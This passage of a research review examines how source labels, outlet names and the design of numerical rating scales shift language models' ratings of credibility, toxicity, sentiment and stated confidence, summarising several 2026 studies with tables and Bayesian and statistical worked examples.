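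Telling a model to weigh the evidence also helps only as far as the model can judge evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and varied how one dissenting source supported its figure. The models followed that source more when it added valid statistics to a description of its method. Impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample, had about 74 percent as much effect, even though the models usually caught that interval when they reviewed the claim by itself.

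Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. That seems too harsh a description of Claude Opus 4.5, whose reliance fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics but only 0.18 for valid ones, on a scale where 1 means following the dissenter completely. But in three of the six models, the checklist didn't noticeably reduce reliance on the impossible statistics, and in two of those, reliance increased.

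### Labels that moved people more than models

Some labels barely affect models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the US and three models to rate, from 1 to 5, the logical accuracy of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each person saw all the comments with the same label, one of four, or with no label.

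| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The "human" label raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points, or 24 percent of the scale's range, but made little difference to their ratings of sound comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings of logical accuracy did not differ significantly between any two labels. Ratings varied more by model than by label. GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments an average of 2.68, while Claude gave them 2.19.

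Germani and Spitale also found shifts of less than one percentage point when the stated author was simply "a person" or "a language model". Their large shifts came from nationality, which Nahar and colleagues didn't test. A nationality or an outlet's name has specific associations, whereas "written by a human" gives almost no information about a comment's logic. The narrow question may also have kept the shifts small in Nahar and colleagues' study, because the comment contained everything needed to judge its logic. Their study therefore doesn't show that models would ignore the name of a well-known newspaper, or that it would influence people more than models.

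### When a name should change a rating

The experiments so far show that source names can change ratings. Whether they should depends on what the user asks. If the user asks how credible an outlet is, the name identifies what to rate, as it did when models rated outlets from the web address alone. If the user asks whether an unchecked claim is likely to be true, the name is evidence. If the user asks how well an article is argued or sourced, the rating should depend only on the text, and any effect of the name is bias.

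Bayes' rule shows how much a name should count as evidence. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Suppose a report claims that a town council secretly voted to sell its library. Before reading it, a resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance of such a vote, or odds of 1 to 4. A careful newspaper is 20 times as likely to publish the story if it is true as if it is false, while a careless website is only twice as likely. In either outlet, good sourcing doubles the odds and bad sourcing halves them. If the report is in the newspaper and badly sourced, the odds that the vote happened are 1/4 × 20 × 1/2 = 2.5, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent.

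| | Well-sourced report | Badly sourced report |
|---|---|---|
| Careful newspaper | 91% | 71% |
| Careless website | 50% | 20% |

The resident should believe the newspaper's badly sourced report more than the website's well-sourced one. This pattern resembles the one in *Brand-as-Memory*, but here it comes from sound reasoning. The outlet changes the odds by a factor of 10 and the sourcing by a factor of 4, so the override ratio on the log-odds scale is ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.66. An override ratio above 1 therefore doesn't prove bias.

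Qwen combined the evidence from outlet reputation and sourcing roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Good sourcing raised its log-odds by similar amounts, 3.29 for high-reputation outlets and 3.21 for the others, and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. This doesn't show that its weights were right, which researchers could check only by knowing how often each outlet's well-sourced and badly sourced reports turn out to be true. Good sourcing may also be weaker evidence on a site that invents its named experts, in which case the two factors wouldn't simply multiply.

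If the resident then obtains the council's minutes and finds no such vote, the newspaper's name should hardly matter. If the question is how well the report is sourced, the two well-sourced versions should get the same score in either outlet. "How credible is this article?" could refer to the sourcing or to the probability that the story is true, so a model could reasonably give two different answers.

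DeepSeek's ratings of the Taiwan statement are harder to defend as a use of evidence. An author's disagreement with their own government is no reason to think their position is less sound. If anything, people often find a statement more convincing when its author had a reason not to make it.

The models that Schuster and colleagues tested used source types more sensibly when no claim was repeated. Given conflicting claims from invented sources, they generally favoured government bodies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users, which is a defensible default when nothing else is known. But when the researchers repeated a claim from the same social media user, the models' preferences moved towards it by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models preferred it to the government's claim. An exact repeat is just as likely whether the claim is true or false,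 so under Bayes' rule it should not affect the models' preferences. A second, independent user should count as some evidence, yet naming two users above a single copy of the claim moved preferences by only 6 points.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that source names can also outweigh relevant information when newer models choose products, hotels and research papers from search results. When one of two items met one fewer requirement, the models picked the worse item in 68 percent of cases if it came from a site they favoured and the better item came from a site they avoided. When the sites were swapped, they picked the worse item in 2 percent of cases. These figures exclude cases where a model selected both items or neither. Relabelling identical items also changed the choices, so hidden differences in quality can't fully explain the preference.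 Supplying missing information about the items reduced the models' reliance on the source, which is consistent with their partly using the name to fill gaps.

A press notice on idw, a German science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study recommends running the same question with and without the source and treating any change as a likely sign of bias. This is good advice when the model rates a text's quality, but when it estimates the probability that an unchecked claim is true, the source can be useful evidence, and an unchanged rating may mean the model is ignoring it. The notice also suggests scoring evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately, which makes it clearer that the rating should depend on the text.

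Hiding the outlet's name from the model that rates an article also keeps the outlet's reputation from counting twice in products that combine an outlet score with an article score. In some cases, this may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three models rated credible news items and fact-checked false claims on a seven-point scale, and the news items scored 2.1 to 2.4 points higher on average. Removing quotations, attribution phrases and the names of American politicians from the false claims barely changed these gaps. However, the claims and news items also differed in format, so the ratings may reflect the type of text as well as its content.

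## The same judgment on different numerical scales

A researcher can change the numbers on a rating scale while keeping the text, the source's name and the question the same. Several experiments from 2026 found that the choice of scale can matter much more than it would if a model first formed a judgment and then converted it to the scale, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Most of these experiments asked about toxicity, sentiment, political leaning or writing quality, but one also asked about the truthfulness of answers, which is close to the credibility of a claim.

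### Converting between ranges

To compare a rating from 1 to 7 with one from 0 to 100, a researcher has to put both on a common range. The usual method is a linear conversion. For a score r on a scale from a to b,

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

is its position between 0 and 1. On a scale from c to d, the same position is c + z(d − c). A 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 has z = 4/6, which becomes 67 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 1 on a scale from −3 to 3. Dividing by the highest score works only for scales that start at 0. It would turn a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7, the exact middle, into 57.

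The formula assumes that the ends of both scales mean the same thing and that equal steps represent equal differences in credibility. The second assumption is doubtful, as verbal labels show. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates claims as pants-on-fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. Spacing these six labels evenly from 0 to 100 puts "half true" at 60 rather than 50.

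Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* that averaging labels also assumes they are evenly spaced. Suppose four people call one claim pants-on-fire and six call it false, while six people call another claim false and four call it true. The most common answer is "false" for both claims. Numbering the labels from 0 (pants-on-fire) to 5 (true) gives averages of 0.6 and 2.6, which reflect the difference between the claims.

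Roitero and colleagues had crowd workers judge 180 statements by American and Australian politicians on scales with 3, 6 or 101 levels. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale. The researchers consider it safer to average ratings on the 101-level scale, partly because workers answered with a slider, which suggests equal distances between levels. This argument is weaker for language models because they write a number instead of moving a slider.

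The choice of scale didn't affect the quality of the workers' judgments. But *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), which reviews similar experiments, reports that people tend to rate the same statements differently on different scales. Ratings from two scales can therefore be equally accurate but not interchangeable.

### Three lengths of scale

Li and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, score 5,497 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, which are standard test sets. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales, waiting about a week or more before scoring the same material on another scale. Models and people could use decimals, such as 3.7, on every scale.

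The table gives intraclass correlations. The second column compares each model's scores on the shortest and longest scales, after conversion to a common range, and averages the result over the six models. The other columns compare the models' average score for each item with the people's average.

| Task | Same model, 0–5 and 0–100 | Models and people, 0–5 | Models and people, 0–10 | Models and people, 0–100 |
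|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.946 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.953 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.826 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.770 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.752 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All tasks together | – | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

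The models rated toxicity almost identically on the two scales, but were much less consistent about the quality of chatbot answers. On that task, the correlation between the two scales was 0.873 for Llama 3.3 and 0.496 for the small model Mistral 7B. Both sets of scores were sampled at temperature 1, so some of the inconsistency may come from random sampling rather than the change of scale.

Li and colleagues conclude that a scale from 0 to 5 gives the best agreement between models and people. But across all tasks, agreement is only 0.013 higher than on the scale from 0 to 100, which is too small a difference to show which scale is better. Agreement varied by more than that when they reran two of the models at other temperatures. Gemini's agreement with people ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 on the scale from 0 to 100, and Llama's ranged from 0.694 to 0.753 on the scale from 0 to 10.

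The weak result on the 0–10 scale is strange, because that scale lies between the other two in length. Some of the weakness may come from the human ratings. Agreement among the six men was 0.904 on the 0–5 scale and 0.898 on the 0–100 scale, but 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. Agreement among the six women hardly changed. Since the human standard also changed with the scale, a lower correlation doesn't show that the models judged worse.

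The figures for all tasks together also overstate agreement on half of the tasks. Typical scores can differ greatly between benchmarks, and models and people may agree on those differences while disagreeing about the items within a benchmark. For rating claims, the relevant row is truthfulness, where agreement between models and people never exceeded 0.565.

One of the truthfulness items attributed the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" to the novelist Michael Cunningham. On a five-point range, people gave this answer 3.07 on average and the models gave it 0. Changing the scale would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about who wrote the line. The benchmark comes with reference answers, so a researcher could test which scale best separates true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues compared the models only with the students, who may have been unsure themselves.

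### A scale with zero in the middle

Toxicity ratings were much less stable in an experiment that included negative numbers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, to rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The experiment used four scales and three levels of prompt detail, which makes 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7, with 10 ratings per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

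Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the models' scores to the range from 1 to 7 and measured their bias and error. Bias is the difference between a model's average score and the people's average. Error is the typical distance between the model's score and the people's score on a single sentence. If a model rates one sentence a point too high and another a point too low, its bias is 0 but its error is 1. The table shows both measures averaged over models and prompts, using the size of each bias without its sign.

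| Scale | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: error | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Across both tasks, the average bias was 0.11 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff take this as evidence that most such ratings are reliable, which is fair if the goal is to estimate the average toxicity of a thousand sentences. For a decision about a single text, the average error matters more than the bias, and it was 0.49 points, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

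Changing only the scale could move a model's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5 percent of the range. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of this effect, because models using it rated sentences as more toxic than people did. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average shift fell from 0.19 to 0.07, close to the average of 0.06 for sentiment ratings.

The likely reason is that models treat 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, the lowest score for toxicity, but a model may give it 0, which converts to 4 on the 1-to-7 scale. If a model that otherwise matched the people's ratings did this with one sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3 points, which is about the size of the bias in the table. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, so 0 is the correct score for a neutral sentence there. The people who rated their success on Schwarz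 and colleagues' ladder also gave higher ratings when the scale had negative numbers.

### What more detailed prompts add

The simplest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment labelled only a few points on the scale. For sentiment, it defined 1 as very negative, 4 as neutral and 7 as very positive. The medium prompt added fuller instructions and three example sentences with their scores. The long prompt described every step of the scale, set out a procedure for reasoning and gave more examples.

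For toxicity, the average bias fell from 0.21 with the simplest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, and the error fell from 0.68 to 0.50. Most of the reduction in bias was on the −3 to 3 scale. On the other three scales, the bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. Adding detail to the prompt made almost no difference to sentiment ratings.

This improvement may have come from the examples rather than the descriptions of the steps. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose example sentences that people had rated near the labelled points and largely agreed on, so the examples showed the models how people used the scale. A test without the examples would isolate the effect of the descriptions.

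Jo and colleagues ran a test closer to that. Their rubric described low, middle and high scores for several aspects of each task, such as insults and threats for toxicity, but contained no rated examples. The rubric did not make ratings more stable when the scale changed. Their simpler prompt already defined the low, middle and high parts of each scale, so the rubric may have had little to clarify. Or the models may have understood the criteria well enough but still converted the same judgment into numbers inconsistently.

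Despite both results, detailed anchors can still help a reader interpret a score, and they give people and models the same instructions. But even a careful description of a 70 doesn't guarantee that the model will use 70 the same way after the scale changes.

### Sixteen scales

Jo and colleagues varied the scale more systematically than anyone else discussed here. They used 16 scales, which combined four lengths (3, 5, 11 and 21 points), two formats (whole numbers only or any number in the range), and ranges with or without negative numbers. An 11-point scale, for example, ran either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5.

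Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Jo and colleagues then compared 40 pairs of scales. The scales in each pair differed in only one feature, which was length in 24 pairs, format in eight and the use of negative numbers in eight.

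They converted all scores to a 0-to-1 scale and divided it into equal thirds. For toxicity, the thirds stood for "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic".

| Feature changed | Average shift per text | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

An average shift of 0.098 is almost 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Jo and colleagues measured how far individual ratings moved, up or down. Upward and downward shifts cancel in a model's average, so their finding and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's can both be true of the same model, even though theirs looks much worse.

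Rounding accounts for some of the movement. Suppose a model's judgments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it rounds each to the nearest point on a three-point scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The judgments would then move by 0.125 on average. Some would also change category. A judgment of 0.3, for example, would move from the lowest third to the middle third because it rounds to 0.5. Rounding would change the category of about 17 percent of the texts.

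Jo and colleagues found that ratings shifted by an average of 0.146 on three-point scales and 0.078 on 21-point scales when they switched between allowing only whole numbers and allowing any number. Between 18 and 20 percent of texts changed category at every scale length. Rounding could explain most of the change on the shortest scales but very little on the 21-point scales, where rounding alone would shift ratings by only 0.0125 on average and move fewer than 2 percent of texts to a different category.

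Another part of the difference may be random variation, because three of the five models sampled their answers at temperature 1 and the measure doesn't subtract the differences that would appear if a model rated a text twice on the same scale. For scales without negative numbers, the comparisons of length also change the starting point, since the shorter scales start at 1 and the longer ones at 0.

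Results varied much more between tasks than between models. Depending on which feature of the scale changed, 29 to 40 percent of comments moved to a different toxicity category, compared with 13 to 15 percent of news sentences and 8 to 10 percent of film reviews that changed category. More reasoning before answering made ratings slightly more stable overall, but it made Qwen3.8 27B less stable when the number of points on the scale changed.

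Negative numbers had the clearest effect on toxicity ratings. When models could give any number in the range, 47 to 52 percent of comments fell into the "extremely toxic" category on scales with negative numbers, compared with 12 to 22 percent on the others. The prompt told the models to use the lowest score for comments with no toxicity, but they seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic". A model doing this might give a mildly rude comment a 2 on the scale from −5 to 5, because 2 is two-fifths of the way from 0 to the top. The linear conversion turns that 2 into 0.7, which counts as extremely toxic.

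The human labels put 43 percent of the comments in the highest category. Agreement with these labels is a good reason to prefer a scale with negative numbers only if the labels measure the same thing as the ratings. The labels record the share of people who called a comment toxic, not how toxic they found it, so a comment that everyone considers slightly toxic gets the highest possible label.

### Turning the scale upside down

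A researcher can also reverse a scale, so that 1 means the most credible instead of the least. To compare the two versions, the researcher subtracts each reversed score from the sum of the scale's end points. On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4.

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely they were, as a typical social media user, to endorse political messages, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). To check their results, they reversed the scale in a second prompt, which asked to what extent the model would support the content online, from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose).

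After the researchers reversed the second set of scores to match the first, the two sets differed by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for passages from news articles, or 26 and 20 percent of the range. The difference was more than one point for 29 percent of the tweets. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical scores.

The test can't show whether the reversal or the new wording caused the differences. The two questions differ slightly in meaning. Someone might be extremely unlikely to endorse a dull report about road repairs (1 on the first scale) but feel neutral about it (3 on the second). Separating the effects would take two more prompts, one that changes only the wording and one that changes only the direction. These would also show whether the reversal has a larger effect with one wording than with the other.

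In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the direction of the scale. Seven models scored material from five benchmarks under a standard rubric and a reversed one with the same criteria. The models also scored everything again under the standard rubric, which showed how often they repeated their own scores.

Gemma 4 31B gave summaries the same quality score 98 percent of the time when it repeated the standard rubric, but only 81 percent of the time when the rubric was reversed. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell from 86 to 82 percent. The reversal affected Gemma about four times as much, but the two models would look almost equally robust if only the reversed-rubric figures were compared. GPT-4o mini's agreement fell the most on this task, from 90 to 65 percent.

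Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency in 30 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs. Kim and colleagues counted only exact matches as agreement, so a change from 4 to 3 counts the same as a change from 4 to 1, and the percentages don't show how far the scores moved.

Even this test changes more than the meaning of the numbers, because the rubric has to list either the descriptions or the scores in reverse order. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) treats the order of a rubric and the labels used for its scores as separate sources of bias. A model could therefore react to the order of the list, as the models in Jung and colleagues' questionnaires did.

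Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the score from the standard scale with the converted score from the reversed scale, and report that this doesn't reduce agreement with human judgments. As with reverse-worded questions, a tendency to write high numbers cancels out if it is equally strong on both scales.

The average is misleading if a model fails to reverse its score on the second scale. For example, if it writes 75 on both scales, the second score converts to 25 and the average is 50. If the model always made this error, every outlet would average exactly 50, so it is worth checking that the two scores roughly agree before averaging them.

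The particular numbers on a scale can also affect ratings. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were highly sensitive to the range they had to use when scoring summaries. One of the ranges was 2 to 4, which has as many whole steps as 1 to 3 and is treated as identical to it by a linear conversion.

### Why the studies favour different scales

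Li and colleagues recommend a scale from 0 to 5, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff got the best results with scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The difference may have little to do with how well models interpret the scales.

| Study | Where models could use fractions | What the ratings were compared with | Preferred scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | On every scale | People's ratings on the same scale | 0 to 5 |
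| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Only from 0 to 1 | People's ratings from 1 to 7 | 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 |
| Jo and colleagues | On half of the scales | The same model's ratings on another scale | No negative numbers for toxicity |

Suppose ten people give a sentence an average rating of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model judges it exactly as they do. If the model has to answer in whole numbers, it will answer 4 and be off by 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 100, it can answer 57, which converts to 4.42. If people's averages are spread evenly, rounding to whole numbers on the 1 to 7 scale adds an average error of about 0.25, even for a perfect judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that error differed by about 0.1 between their coarse and fine scales, so rounding could account for the whole difference.

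Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removed this advantage of long scales. A model could express the same judgment as 3.4 out of 5 or 68 out of 100, so their result doesn't show that five or six whole-number steps are enough for a model. They also used older models than Vaugrante and Hagendorff did and ran them without extended reasoning. Toxicity was the only subject the two studies shared, and Li and colleagues' ranking of the scales for toxicity rests on 25 items.

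An ICC also depends directly on how much the items differ, unlike the average error in points. Differences in scales and measures help to explain why toxicity looks stable in one study and unstable in another. Li and colleagues used no negative numbers and reported an ICC, while Jo and colleagues used negative numbers on half of their scales and counted texts that crossed a boundary.

Which model looks best can depend on the scale. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three models for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. A team that picks a model using one scale may therefore have the wrong model if it later uses another scale. Combining ratings from three models reduced bias by more than a third. Combining three scales helped much less with toxicity once the researchers had left out the scale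 from −3 to 3.

### Whether credibility is a stable task

Li and colleagues' results for truthfulness are the closest evidence on the credibility of claims. Ratings of truthfulness were less stable across scales than ratings of toxicity, and models agreed with people about as little as they did on the quality of summaries. The models had to weigh factual accuracy, completeness and the avoidance of common misconceptions, and give a single number. A credibility rating also combines several criteria, and a change of scale could alter how a model weighs them.

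As with toxicity, a credibility rating of 0 is ambiguous because it could mean that a site is unknown or that it is untrustworthy. A scale from 0 to 100 with a defined 0 is therefore safer than one from −100 to 100. Yang and Menczer didn't test whether offering −1 for unknown sites changed how the models used 0.

Ratings of well-known outlets may still look very stable because the outlets differ widely in credibility. Suppose each of two scales adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the outlets' credibility has a standard deviation of 30 points, as it might in a test that includes both Reuters and Natural News, the ICC between the scales is 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.90. If that standard deviation is only 10 points, as it might be in a test of twenty regional newspapers, the ICC falls to 0.50, although the individual ratings are just as unstable as before.

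Credibility rating is therefore probably closer to the unstable tasks, except when a user only wants to separate outlets with excellent reputations from notorious ones. Most cut-off decisions concern the outlets in between. If credibility ratings moved as much as Jo and colleagues' scores did, a change of scale would shift a typical outlet's rating by about 10 points, enough to move a rating of 65 below NewsGuard's threshold of 60.

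## Stated confidence from 0 to 100 and the pull of round numbers

A scale from 0 to 100 avoids the trouble with negative numbers, but models use very few of its 101 points. The most detailed measurements are of verbalized confidence, where a model answers a question and then states how sure it is. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; earlier titled *Rescaling Confidence*) tested how the choice of scale affects stated confidence.

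Confidence in an answer differs from the credibility of a source, but a model writes both numbers the same way, as the most likely next piece of text, so a tendency to write 95 could affect either. Confidence is easier to study because researchers can check it against an answer key.

### Three favourite numbers

Dai and Wang gave six models 3,136 questions: 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The models ran at temperature zero.

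| Model | Most common number | Share of three most common | Different numbers used | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy at most common number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 79% |
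| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 71% |

Three numbers accounted for 78.2 to 92.1 percent of answers, depending on the model, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. The models were also overconfident. Gemini, for example, was wrong about one time in five when it gave a confidence of 100.

Entropy summarizes how widely a model spreads its answers. If pᵢ is the share of answers that fall on number i, then

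H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A model that always gives the same number has an entropy of 0 bits. Using two numbers equally often gives 1 bit, using four gives 2 bits, and using all 101 gives log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. The reported values of 0.95 to 1.88 bits are equivalent to using only about two to four numbers equally often.

Some of these entropies are too low to be consistent with the shares in the table. Gemini's answers fall into three groups: 68.4 percent at 100, 23.7 percent at the next two numbers and 7.9 percent at all the others. The entropy of the three groups is 1.16 bits, and splitting a group into separate numbers can only raise it, so Gemini's reported entropy of 0.95 can't be right. The same check rules out the entropies for GPT-5.2 and both Qwen models. The shares alone show severe heaping, but the mismatch is a reason to check the paper's other statistics.

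### Measuring whether confidence is informative

Ratings heaped on a few numbers can still be useful if most answers rated 95 are right and most rated 80 are wrong. Calibration doesn't measure whether ratings separate right answers from wrong ones in this way. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives 90 percent confidence on every question and gets 90 percent of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

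AUROC, which Yang and Menczer called AUC, measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Dai and Wang report values from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, where 0.5 would be no better than chance.

Gemini's AUROC of 0.79 is also inconsistent with the other figures. On the mathematics problems, 25 of every 100 Gemini answers were wrong, and about 14.5 of those had a stated confidence of 100. A right answer can at best tie with a wrong answer rated 100, so even if Gemini had sorted all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC on these problems would be 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.58 for MMLU and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, so the average can't reach 0.79.

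The paper relies mainly on a third measure, meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which comes from research on human perception. The simpler quantity d′ measures how well someone tells two things apart. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its hit rate H is the share of positive reviews that it calls positive, and its false alarm rate F is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. Then

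d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent has a d′ of about 2.

As Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*, meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a model's d′ is 2, but its confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5. The efficiency ratio meta-d′/d′ is then 0.75, which means that a quarter of the information behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. Dividing by d′ accounts for task difficulty, since harder tasks make confidence less informative even for an ideal observer, to the point where someone guessing at random can't tell which guesses are correct.

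Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the ratio to the kind of task it was designed for. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium chose between two answers, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, then rated their confidence on a five-level scale. All three had ratios below 1 on every task. On at least one task, Mistral used essentially only two of the five levels, so ratings can heap on a few values even when the scale is short.

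### Longer scales, raised floors and odd ranges

Dai and Wang first varied the length of the scale. For this test they added a small model, Llama 3 8B, to the other six, and the table shows averages over all seven.

| Scale | Meta-d′ | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

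Every model had its highest ratio on the 0–20 scale. The gain over the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point.

The second manipulation kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60, with the lowest number still defined as no confidence. Raising the bottom to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the average ratio of the six main models from 0.77 to 0.58.

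Both models responded to the new bottom of the scale by giving answers in a narrower range. The central 90 percent of GPT-5.2's answers spanned 12.4 points on the scale from 0 to 100 but only 2.9 points on the scale from 60 to 100. For Qwen3-30B, the span shrank from 7.8 points to 1.2. The shorter scale still had 40 points, more than either model's original span.

The third manipulation used unusual ranges, such as 0 to 73 and 14 to 86. Multiples of five still made up 68 to 83 percent of answers on the ranges about 72 points wide, compared with 89 to 97 percent on the standard scale. The range from 3 to 38 caused the most trouble. Between 58 and 68 percent of answers were multiples of five, although only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are. Answers also fell outside the range, at rates from 8.6 percent for GPT-5.2 to 21.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. These rates count only answers that missed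 the range by more than 5 percent of its width, which here means 40 or above, or 1 or below.

In one of two checks that covered fewer models, GPT-5.2 answered the MMLU questions with the end labels reversed, so that the lowest number meant certainty. Its efficiency ratio fell by 0.03 on both the 0–100 and 0–20 scales. The drop was small, but GPT-5.2 was the strongest model on this measure, and reversals often affect weaker models more.

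The other check raised the temperature for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each number with the probability it assigns to that number. Multiples of five still made up 88.1 percent of GPT-5.2's answers on the scale from 0 to 100, down from 94.2 percent at temperature zero. The clustering is therefore present in the model's probabilities and doesn't come from always picking the most likely number. The advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Maverick at all three temperatures tested.

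### Whether 0 to 20 is really better

The efficiency ratio needs a d′ that comes from the task, but these questions don't provide one. A mathematics problem with an open answer has no two categories to tell apart, so it has no hits or false alarms in the usual sense. Dai and Wang instead calculate d′ from confidence. In their formula, H is the share of right answers with confidence above some threshold, and F is the corresponding share of wrong answers. Their formula for meta-d′ is the same, except that the threshold can differ.

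Fleming and Lau call this quantity "type 2 d′" and distinguish it from meta-d′. They advise against it because it assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers are both normally distributed with equal variance, which is generally false. When the assumption fails, the result changes with the threshold.

For example, suppose 80 percent of a model's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong answers have a confidence above 80, while 50 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones have a confidence above 95. The formula gives 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 for the first cutoff and 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 for the second. Both results describe the same confidence ratings, and neither measures how much information the model had when it answered, so dividing the first by the second to get 0.85 doesn't show an efficiency of 85 percent.

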